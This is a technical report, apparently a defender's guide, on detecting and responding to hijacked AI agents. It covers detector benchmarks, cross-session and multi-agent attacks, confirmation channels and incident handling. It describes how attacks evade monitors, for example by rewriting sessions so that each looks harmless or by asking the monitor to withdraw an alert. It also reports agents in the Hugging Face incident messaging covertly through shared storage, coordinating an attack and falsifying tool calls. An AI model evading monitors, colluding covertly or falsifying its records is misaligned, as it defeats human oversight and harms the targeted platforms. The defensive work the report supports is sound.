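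Most of AlignmentCheck's alerts would be false if 2% of sessions were hijacked. With Llama, it flagged 90.0% of successful attacks and 17.3% of harmless traces. In 1,000 sessions, it would raise 18 true alerts and about 170 false ones, a precision of 0.096. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% of successful attacks and 3.8% of harmless traces, which would give about 18 true alerts and 37 false ones, a precision of 0.320.

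Claude's advantage is less certain than these figures suggest. Its false-positive rate is based on roughly 15 false alarms among 392 harmless traces, and the 95% interval for its precision runs from 0.203 to 0.591. On AgentDrift, Claude raised more false alarms than Llama and had a precision of only 0.054, though Llama may have had an advantage because a model from the Llama family wrote the traces. An operator choosing a language model for AlignmentCheck therefore can't rely on either benchmark to show which will work better on the operator's own traffic.

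### Near-perfect scores and text artefacts

The text model reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.996 within AgentDojo, but only 0.520 when Abbasi and colleagues moved it from one to the other. With the threshold used on AgentDrift, it flagged no AgentDojo traces. It had learned text artefacts, wording patterns left by how the data was produced that have little to do with how a hijacked agent behaves.

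In AgentDrift, each category of trace has its own templates. For example, "2026" appears in 74.2% of ordinary harmless training traces but only 4.6% of attacked ones. Removing all digits barely changed the text model's score, because many other words also indicated the category.

AgentDojo's attacks repeat a few fixed phrases. Five of these phrases appear in 99.6% of successful attacks and in none of the harmless traces, so a simple text search for them has an AUROC of 0.998. The same phrases also appear in 94.7% of failed attacks, so the search mostly detects injection attempts, whether or not they succeed. An attacker outside the benchmark has no reason to use those phrases.

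These results cast doubt on other high scores from the same benchmarks, because a more complex detector can learn the same artefacts without anyone noticing. More generally, any feature that an attacker can set is unreliable evidence.

### Evidence on attacks between agents

All of these tests use instructions hidden in tool outputs, and none of the traces is an A2A conversation. The detectors also scored each session after it ended, so recall measures the share of hijacks an analyst could identify later, not how many harmful actions the detector would have prevented. Agent session smuggling may leave different evidence, such as a long series of clarifying questions. The precision formula still applies, but the recall and false-positive rates from these tests may not.

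Apparently no one has published a test of a detector on recorded hijacks of real A2A sessions. The closest test is one of two simulations by Zhang and colleagues, in which an outside agent sends messages to a company's agent to obtain a secret key. As in A2A, the monitor can record the outsider's messages but not its reasoning or other actions. The monitor flagged every attack run in the recorded traces of both simulations. The selection rules reduced the language model's token use by more than 80% compared with reviewing every action.

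This is encouraging, but the outside agent acts as a client when it approaches the company's agent, whereas session smuggling comes from the remote agent. Some of the monitor's detections may also have been refusals by the language model's provider, which sometimes blocked requests to review a trace, usually a malicious one. Zhang and colleagues counted each blocked request as an alert.

Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, tested a detector on attacks that spread through a group of cooperating agents. *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) includes attacks spread across two to five agents, but a language model generated the traces from templates because public datasets contain few labelled examples. Those traces could contain the same artefacts that misled the text model.

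### A test on local sessions

An operator has to create its own test. It can record ordinary sessions with trusted partners, add harmless sessions likely to look suspicious, and stage attacks from a remote agent it controls. *TraceAegis* did something similar, collecting logs from a technology company's agent while an internal team attacked it.

The operator should first check that the logs match each tool call with its own result. An earlier version of Abbasi and colleagues' study matched some of them incorrectly because some models left the tool-call identifiers empty or reused them. Correcting the error changed the content of 413 of the 2,686 AgentDojo traces.

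The study ends with seven recommendations for researchers. Adapted for an operator and put in working order, they become the following procedure:

1. Fix the threshold on one set of sessions and test it on another. Do not adjust it after seeing the results. If the detector uses tool names and will meet new tools, train it with dropout.
2. Calculate tool coverage. Keep some tools out of the training data, and in an A2A system keep some partners out as well, so that the test shows what happens when the agent meets new ones.
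3. Calculate precision at several prevalences, such as 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 10%, and give a margin of error. Report AUROC and prevalence-weighted average precision as well. The latter combines the precision at every possible threshold for an assumed prevalence. At 2%, it was 0.232 for the combined model and 0.022 for random guessing.
4. Report the false-positive rate separately for ordinary sessions, suspicious-looking harmless sessions and attacks that the agent resisted. Report recall separately for each kind of attack, since a detector that finds every data leak may miss every unrequested purchase.
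5. Run a simple word-based detector on the same sessions. If it is almost perfect, the staged attacks are probably too easy to recognise by their wording, and the testers should rewrite them. Check too whether the main detector's result depends on features that outsiders control.
6. If a detector trained elsewhere performs badly, train the same design on local sessions and test it again. This shows whether the problem lies in the old training data or in the design. State how the test treats failed attacks, because the choice can change the result. Counting them as harmless raised the combined model's AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.473 to 0.626, although it still couldn't tell successful attacks from ordinary sessions.
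7. Test a ready-made monitor in the same way, using the decision rule that comes with it. Count the requests that its language model refuses to answer, and repeat some of the others. Claude refused 174 requests in the AgentDojo test, each of which AlignmentCheck's default rule turned into a flag. When Abbasi and colleagues repeated about 500 requests to each model, both models gave the same answer 97% of the time.

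The number of harmless sessions the test needs depends on how rare attacks are. If 0.1% of sessions are attacks and the detector catches 80% of them, at least half of its alerts will be real only if its false-positive rate is 0.08% or lower. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,750 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Rejecting a poor detector takes far fewer sessions. Five false alarms in 100 harmless sessions imply a false-positive rate of at least 1.6%. At the same attack rate, fewer than 6% of that detector's alerts would be real, even if it caught every attack.

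## Attacks spread over many sessions or agents

Abbasi and colleagues scored each session separately, which an attacker can exploit by spreading an attack over several sessions. A malicious research assistant could ask about one of the user's holdings each week and know the whole portfolio within months, without any single session looking unusual. An attacker could also divide the work among many agents that each send only a few messages, or change a partner's behaviour so slowly that the change becomes part of each new baseline of normal behaviour.

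A detector that combines sessions can add up evidence that is too weak to matter in any one session. Suppose 1 partner in 1,000 is malicious, and a certain question is twice as likely to come from a malicious partner as from an honest one. One session with that question raises the probability that the partner is malicious from 0.1% to 0.2%. Ten such sessions multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the probability to about 51%. But this assumes that the sessions are independent. If an honest partner's software always asks the question, ten sessions provide little more evidence than one.

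Other attacks leave no suspicious sign in any single session. An agent might read a configuration file in one session, summarise it in another and send the summary outside the company in a third. The theft is visible only when the sessions are viewed together. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) points out that agent memory, files, database entries and the attacker's own records can all carry information between sessions. Expiring old A2A contexts therefore doesn't prevent these attacks.

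### One agent over many sessions

Azarafrooz built a benchmark, CSTM-Bench, to test whether detectors can find such attacks. It has two sets of 54 scenarios. Each scenario is a series of about 20 sessions with an agent doing a job such as customer support or financial advice, and a written policy lists what the agent must not do. Each set contains 26 attacks of different types, 14 ordinary harmless scenarios and 14 harmless ones that resemble attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals.

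A fixed plan divides each attack into steps, and a language model writes each session without access to the others. An attack contains about four harmful messages on average, padded with ordinary text and surrounded by harmless sessions.

In the original set, a model that read one session at a time flagged all 26 attacks, so none of them actually required a detector to combine sessions. Azarafrooz therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite the 113 sessions that this judge had flagged, while keeping the file names, web addresses and other details that connect them. The judge then passed 90 of the rewritten sessions. In 12 of the 26 attacks, it no longer flagged any session. (The paper also gives this number as 14, but its results support 12.)

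The benchmark compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The single-session judge flags a scenario if it flags any session in it. After the last session, the full-log reader receives every message in order. The memory reader receives only 50 items, which a separate program selects as the most surprising.

| Detector | Original attacks flagged (of 26) | Rewritten attacks flagged (of 26) | Ordinary harmless scenarios flagged (of 14) | Attack-like harmless scenarios flagged (of 14) |
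|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session judge | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full-log reader | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Memory reader | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The memory reader did best on the rewritten set, mostly because it caught more of the 14 attacks in which at least one session still looked suspicious by itself. It flagged 13 of those, compared with eight for the full-log reader. Among the other 12 attacks, which the single-session judge missed completely, the memory reader found six and the full-log reader found five, so connecting sessions better explains little of its lead.

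The full-log reader missed the remaining six even though the suspicious sessions were in its input. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, in which a few harmful sessions among many harmless ones have little influence on the verdict. The longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window, so a larger window would not have helped. The rewritten sessions also presented the work as authorised, and the model often accepted this. An operator could check such claims against its own approval records, but the benchmark did not test that.

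Reading many sessions together also exposes the monitor to attack. Messages that look harmless separately can combine into an instruction to the model reviewing the log. Some attacks in CSTM-Bench end with a request to withdraw the alert, and the benchmark counts a withdrawn alert as a missed attack. In a real system, nothing in the monitored messages should be able to cancel an alert.

Each set has only 26 attacks, so the detectors' uncertainty ranges overlap. All the models came from Anthropic, and Azarafrooz has not released the program that selected the 50 items. The memory reader's false alarms would also be a problem in practice. If 2% of such series contained an attack, only about one alert in eight would be real. However, the benchmark deliberately makes half of its harmless scenarios difficult, which may raise the false alarm rate.

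### Many agents at once

Attackers may divide an attack among many clients of the same agent. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) simulated this with an invented city service and between 10 and 10,000 identities. Each identity sent three valid requests, but together the identities could map the service's records. The detectors had access to the requests and responses but had no information about which identities were cooperating.

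The study included 160 harmless runs and 280 attacks. Tavakkoli and colleagues trained the detectors on two attack policies, meaning ways of dividing up the requests, then tested them on new runs of those two and on five unfamiliar policies. One detector divided the traffic into windows of up to 64 requests and measured features such as how many requests were for records that nobody had requested before. It then compared two statistical models based on the normal distribution:

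score = log p(features | known attack) − log p(features | harmless traffic)

The score is positive when the features fit a known attack better than they fit harmless traffic. Another detector kept a cumulative sum of similar scores, adjusted for the amount of traffic. A hybrid version also used a handwritten score and a measure of which identities requested which records.

| Detector | Known policies | New policies | Harmless runs flagged |
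|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-distribution model | 100% | 3% | 0 of 160 |
| Cumulative sum | 75% | 20.5% | 2 of 160 |
| Hybrid cumulative sum | 48.75% | 21.5% | 1 of 160 |

The cumulative sums generalised better but still missed almost four in five attacks that used a new policy. The normal-distribution model failed partly because of its threshold. Its AUROC on new policies was 0.748, slightly higher than the cumulative sum's 0.703, so it ranked many attacks above harmless runs, but very few attacks scored high enough to raise an alarm.

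Detection also depended on the number of identities. The hybrid detected 85.7% of attacks with 10,000 identities and 31.4% with 1,000, but none with 100 or 10. The simpler cumulative sum detected 52.9% with 100 identities and, judging by its published rates, none with 10. An A2A operator with 20 partners is therefore in the range where these detectors had the least evidence.

Sometimes no detector can work. If harmless runs and attacks are equally common, the highest accuracy any detector can achieve is:

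best accuracy = ½ × (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of traffic, which is 0 when they look identical and 1 when they never overlap. The best possible accuracy is 60% at a distance of 0.2 and 50%, the same as guessing, at 0. When the traffic looks identical, the operator has to limit what the service reveals or require clients to show why they need the information. One option is to cap the number of different records each client organisation can obtain.

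The identities followed scripts instead of using language models, and each run had a clear beginning and end. Real traffic is continuous, so a cumulative sum has more time to reach its alarm level by chance. An operator who sets the threshold on short test runs should expect more false alarms in real use.

### Gradual change that becomes normal

An operator who regularly updates the baseline can miss a slow attack. Suppose exchanges with the research assistant have a median of 2 log rows and a MAD of 1, and the assistant makes each exchange one row longer every month. If the operator rebuilds the baseline monthly, a typical session scores only 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67, far below the threshold of 3. Against the original baseline, a typical session scores (7 − 2) / 1.4826 = 3.4 by the fifth month and raises an alarm.

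The baseline may also be wrong from the start. Agents at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another in May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. A baseline built from June's traffic could have included those notes as normal behaviour.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on many agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

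These agents accepted tasks from one another, though no outsider had hijacked them. In a random sample of 30, nine had received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent.

Monitoring an official message channel would have recorded none of this, because the agents had no such channel. They wrote their messages into a shared store for software packages. To reconstruct the communication, a monitor would have needed several kinds of record:

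- **Writes to shared storage.** The main message board contained about 1.2 million entries, mostly pieces of files. The agents also used other places, so recording one location would have missed some messages.
- **The agent behind each entry.** Agents chose their own names and could post under someone else's. Until early July, shortly before this test, many agents had also shared one login to the store, according to OpenAI, so a login record could not have told those earlier agents apart.
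- **The time of each action.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which METR had to reconstruct.
- **A copy outside the agents' control.** About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified tool calls. Those it found were small tests, but a monitor can't rely only on records that an agent can alter.

With these records, a simple rule could have detected the communication, because isolated agents should exchange no messages and even one is a deviation. The activity also spread quickly, with 53 agents posting 1,188 messages in the first three hours. Counting the different agents writing to the store would have revealed the spread even if each agent's messages looked harmless. Detection is harder in an A2A system, where agents are supposed to communicate and the monitor has to distinguish normal cooperation from an attack.

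Learning normal behaviour from the store would have been risky. METR estimated that fewer than 5% of the entries that were not messages looked like ordinary use, so removing the messages would not have left a clean history.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to agents using the board, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue.

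OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. No independent test supports this yet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) did not cover how well the safeguards worked.

### The cost of a longer and wider view

Storing old sessions is usually cheaper than having a language model read them. Sessions in CSTM-Bench average about 2,100 tokens. An assistant with 5,000 sessions of that length a month would produce about 125 million tokens a year, or 125 times what a model with a one-million-token window can read at once. Rereading the log after every session adds to the cost, as it does when AlignmentCheck rereads earlier actions within a session.

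METR's larger-scale investigation used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI supplied free, over six days. AI agents did much of the analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. A cumulative sum needs only one stored number per partner, but that number cannot show what the partner learned.

Keeping the full text creates a privacy risk because it stores months of users' financial conversations in one place. An operator could delete the text sooner and keep only a label for each kind of information disclosed, such as "one holding" or "account balance". The operator could then see that someone was slowly collecting a user's portfolio without having to store the portfolio. None of these studies tested the idea, and once the text is deleted, a wrong label could hide a disclosure permanently.

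Waiting for more evidence also delays the alert. In SwarmReconGuard, the median delay was 1.1 seconds for the cumulative sum and 35.7 seconds for the hybrid version. The full-log reader in CSTM-Bench produced no verdict until every session had ended. Long-term monitoring therefore can't replace an immediate check on purchases or on messages sent outside the company.

A monitor that combines sessions by partner must also recognise the same partner each time. The memory reader missed a rewritten attack in which the attacker changed identity between sessions, but the full-log reader found it. In an A2A system, the operator could group sessions by the key that signs the partner's Agent Card. A repeated key links sessions to the same key holder but doesn't identify them, and an attacker can create new keys. The operator would also need to know which keys belong to the same organisation, and a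 chain of agents may hide this.

Some attacks are visible only if companies combine their records. A malicious research assistant might collect one fact from each of 20 clients, and each client would record what looked like a normal session. The clients could share the assistant's key and the kinds of information it requested without sharing conversations. But they would have to use the same identifier for the assistant, and even this limited record could reveal which companies use it and what they are researching.

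## Acting on an alert

When a detector flags a session, the operator usually has to respond before knowing whether anyone hijacked it. Ending every flagged session would stop some attacks, but it would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work, because most alerts are false when attacks are rare. The operator therefore also needs milder responses.

| Response | When it fits | Confidence needed | Cost if the alert is false |
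|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | Little harm, easy to undo | Any | Storage |
| Inspect more closely | Harm unclear | Low | Delay, or the price of a language model's review |
| Ask for confirmation | One serious or irreversible action | Low | The user's attention |
| Withhold a tool | Serious harm through a tool the task doesn't need | Low | Little, unless the task needed the tool after all |
| End the session | Private data is leaving, or the partner keeps sending unrelated instructions | Moderate to high | The user's task fails |
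| Quarantine the agent | Harm could reach other users or agents | High | Everyone who relies on the agent loses it |

A simple comparison of costs helps with the choice. Blocking an action is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the alert is real, H is the harm that blocking would prevent, and C is the harm done by blocking a legitimate action. If someone can undo the action, H is only the effort and expense of undoing it, plus any damage in the meantime. If 7.6% of alerts are real, as with the combined model at 2% prevalence, blocking is justified only if H is more than about 12 times C (0.924 / 0.076). An unrequested share purchase could easily meet that threshold, but an unusual news search would not.

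Vendors' default severity ratings can't reflect how much harm a hijacked agent could do to a particular operator. Google Cloud's *AI Agent Anomalous Access to Metadata Service* describes an alert for an agent that tries to fetch a service account's login token. Google rates the alert Low by default and tells operators to start by reviewing its details. An operator whose service account can move money should probably rate it higher.

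After an A2A session ends, the financial assistant's program may still have the research assistant's messages in its model's input, so it should start any new attempt from the user's request alone. It should also send the research assistant a generic refusal, since a detailed one could reveal which rule caught the attack.

Quarantine is the most disruptive response, and it can isolate the wrong agent. In Xu and colleagues' tests, groups of agents answered far fewer questions correctly when G-Safeguard isolated suspicious agents than when AcMAS corrected those agents' responses. When a relayed instruction leads to a harmful call, the agent that made the call may be honest, and isolating it leaves the source of the instruction running.

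Many alerts won't involve an attacker. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*, Google DeepMind analysed one million of its agents' coding tasks and found that most of the flagged problems came from overzealous agents. An agent like that needs narrower permissions or clearer instructions.

### Checks before an action and audits afterwards

DeepMind's plan for controlling its own agents lets reviewers check low-risk, reversible actions in the logs later, but requires real-time blocking for high-risk ones. Daniel Fabian, who leads Google's red teams, explains in IT-Administrator's *KI gegen KI* that an agent may have reached its goal before an analyst opens the alert.

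Google's demonstration agent for customer refunds uses both kinds of check. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes an attack in which a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000. A gateway outside the language model applies fixed rules, including transaction limits, and can block the refund before it happens. The agent also signs every change it makes to the database, and a separate background audit checks the signatures. If an attacker later edits a $149 refund in the database to $10,000, the signature no longer matches and the audit raises an alert.

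The signature shows which agent made a change, but not whether the user wanted it. If the financial assistant signed its trades this way, the ten smuggled shares would have a valid signature and pass the audit. Likewise, if the gateway capped refunds at the value of the order, it would still let through a $149 refund that the customer wasn't owed.

An operator can test a blocking rule by running it in a log-only mode for a few weeks and counting the legitimate actions it would have stopped. Google's *Cisco AI Defense*, a guide to a security add-on for agents, describes a "monitor" mode and an "enforce" mode.

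### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google also offers an audit that looks for unusual behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* covered the announcement in April 2026. In September the product, Agent Anomaly Detection, was in private preview. It analyses agents' logs and traces in layers:

1. Statistical checks and small machine-learning models scan all traffic and pick out unusual sessions.
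2. A language model examines those sessions in depth and gives a verdict with a written explanation.
3. Where a case needs a closer look, a further analysis covers individual tool calls and the history of their arguments.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, each time from a different starting point, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. The calls may produce no errors and break no explicit policy. The statistical pass flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive, and the language model identifies the pattern as systematic scraping. The system reports resource exhaustion with Critical severity and a probability of 95%. It recommends limiting or blocking the tool for that user, adding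 authorisation checks for bulk access, and setting an alert for similar requests.

An employee checking stock might produce the same calls as a scraper. Limiting the rate of calls is a better first step than blocking the tool, because it slows a scraper and the operator can easily reverse it.

The layered design saves money because the language model reads only a fraction of the traffic, but it misses any attack that the statistical pass doesn't flag. If, hypothetically, the statistical pass flagged 80% of attacks and the language model confirmed 90% of those, the system would catch 72% of all attacks. The statistical pass would probably flag Unit 42's long data leak, but it might miss the much shorter share purchase unless it also gives weight to rare tools.

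Google runs the analysis outside the live session, so it doesn't delay the agent, but it also can't stop the action being analysed. An application can fetch the findings, compare their severity and probability with thresholds, and then block later tool calls or halt a later turn. That might have prevented a second share purchase. To prevent the first, the operator would need a check that runs before the tool call. Google's semantic governance policies, a separate product that entered public preview in June, do this by comparing each proposed call with the user's intent and the company's written rules.

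Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* gives no recall or false-positive rate. The 95% in the inventory example is a confidence score, which Google Cloud's code reference defines as the likelihood that a session contains "a true anomaly". The reference gives no figures for how often high-scoring sessions turn out to contain one. A true anomaly may also be harmless, like the stock check. An operator could review 100 findings with scores near 0.95 to see whether about 95 are true anomalies, and separately count how many were attacks.

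Access is still limited. The overview directs customers to a request form, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* contain no entry for the product up to 21 October 2026. Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy, shows no change up to 16 November. The product covers only agents that run on Google's Agent Runtime, use its Agent Development Kit for Python, and keep logs in the United States that include the text of prompts and responses. A company could therefore monitor its own financial assistant, but not a research assistant that another organisation runs elsewhere.

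### Confirmation through a separate channel

Unit 42 considers human approval of sensitive actions the most effective defence against session smuggling, provided the language model can't influence the request for approval. A hijacked financial assistant might ask in the chat, "Shall I complete the remaining steps for your briefing?" A user who says yes wouldn't know that one of the steps is a share purchase. Unit 42 therefore wants the surrounding program to pause the action and ask the user for approval itself, outside the chat.

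The person must see the exact action, because a summary written by the model could hide the change that matters. The program should copy the details straight from the pending tool call. For a share purchase, these are the number of shares, the company, the price and the account. Showing the user's original request for news next to these details makes the mismatch obvious. The approval should expire after a few minutes and cover only those details, so that a hijacked agent cannot get approval for ten shares and then order a thousand.

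The channel also has to be one the agent can't access. If the financial assistant can read the user's email and open links, it could approve a request that arrives by email.

Google leaves more of this to AI in its Gemini assistant. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a separate AI agent that judges each action before Gemini takes it and is meant to ask the user first if the consequences could be serious. For some sensitive steps, the user takes over the browser. An agent can judge the impact of actions that no rule anticipated, but it could misjudge one, whereas a fixed rule on the share-buying tool would require the user to be asked every time.

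Confirmation has limits even when it works as intended. According to Google's guidance on agent security, developers should consider whether an agent acts when the user may not be present. In that case, the program should cancel an unconfirmed action after a set time. A user may also approve a sale because the research assistant invented bad news. Data leaks are even harder to catch through confirmation, because few users would check every ordinary message to a partner.

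The main objection to requiring human approval is that frequent requests wear people down until they approve without reading. At launch, Google's code-security tool, CodeMender, required users to confirm every disk write and command by default. Users can skip these approvals, and in October Google added a warning for those who do so while the tool's sandbox is off. Unit 42 doesn't address how many requests a person can handle.

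This is a good reason to ask for confirmation rarely. The operator can ban actions that a task never needs, allow those that are easy to undo, and require confirmation only for irreversible actions that the task might need. Since 30 October, Google's tool for controlling a computer has let developers choose which kinds of action, such as financial transactions, need confirmation. Administrators can make some of these confirmations compulsory across a company.

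### The reviewers' workload

A user can say immediately whether they wanted ten shares, but working out why the assistant tried to buy them is a job for a security analyst. The combined model in Abbasi and colleagues' tests would produce 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions at 2% prevalence. If each takes five minutes to review:

203 × 5 = 1,015 minutes, or about 17 hours

For an assistant with 5,000 sessions a month, reviewing the 203 alerts would take about 85 hours, roughly half of one full-time job. At 50,000 sessions, the work would take more than five full-time reviewers. Only about 15 of the 203 alerts would be real. If tired reviewers dismissed a third of those, the whole system would catch 51% of attacks instead of 77%.

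Reviewing only the flagged sessions that contain an irreversible action reduces the workload. The shares in this table are assumptions, and an operator would have to measure the actual share.

| Assumed share of flagged sessions with an irreversible action | Alerts to review per 1,000 sessions | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 203 | 16.9 hours |
| 50% | 102 | 8.5 hours |
| 25% | 51 | 4.2 hours |
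| 10% | 20 | 1.7 hours |

The time saved depends on which actions count as irreversible. Nobody can take back a portfolio once the financial assistant has sent it to another company, so the definition has to include disclosures of private data as well as purchases, which will raise the share of alerts that need review. A narrower definition would save more time but leave leaks like the one in Unit 42's demonstration unreviewed. Analysts should also check a random sample of the remaining alerts. Reviewing ten takes 50 minutes and may reveal a kind of harm that the definition missed.

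A language model could do the first review instead, as in Google's design. If it kept 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones, about 33 alerts would remain, which would take 2.7 hours to review. Those rates are also assumptions and may be optimistic, because a harmless session that triggers one detector may also trigger the next.

The five minutes cover only the work. An alert sent at two in the morning may go unanswered until nine, so the program should hold any irreversible action until someone responds.

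### Keeping evidence and restoring an agent

The operator should save the evidence before ending a session or resetting an agent, because either step can erase it. The full trace comes first, including the version of the Agent Card that the model read. The operator should then add:

- the detector's version, score and threshold, and the features behind the alert
- the action that the program held or blocked
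- exactly what the confirmation request showed, who answered it and when
- the contents of the agent's memory at the time
- the analyst's verdict and the reasons for it

The agent must not be able to change this record, because METR found falsified tool calls in the transcripts of the Hugging Face incident. A missing entry doesn't prove that nothing happened. Google's *BigQuery Agent Analytics*, the guide to a logging add-on for agents, warns that one of the add-on's modes does not guarantee that every entry will arrive. For purchases and outgoing messages, the operator can compare the log with the broker's or network's own records.

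After a false alarm, the operator can restore the agent at once and add the session to the harmless examples used to set the threshold. After a real attack, the operator should find out how the attacker's instruction got in, remove it from every memory and stored card, and replace any credentials the agent could have exposed before restoring the agent.

Google's platform keeps unchangeable versions of deployed agents and a history of their memories, which makes it easier to restore an agent to an earlier state. But an earlier version has the same weakness that let the attack succeed. Restoring the program but not its memory could also leave the harmful instruction in that memory.

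The operator should then replay the recorded attack against the repaired agent, with its tools disconnected from real accounts. A single refusal is weak evidence that the repair worked, because a language model can respond differently each time. Even if the attack fails in 30 out of 30 replays, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The operator should therefore return the agent to service in stages, starting with read-only tools and a small fraction of traffic, and restore the share-buying tool last.

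A client's operator can't inspect or repair another company's research assistant. If that company explains the cause convincingly and replaces the assistant's keys, the operator can treat the assistant as a new agent with no history and send it only requests that contain no private data. If the company can't explain what happened, the operator has no good reason to reconnect.
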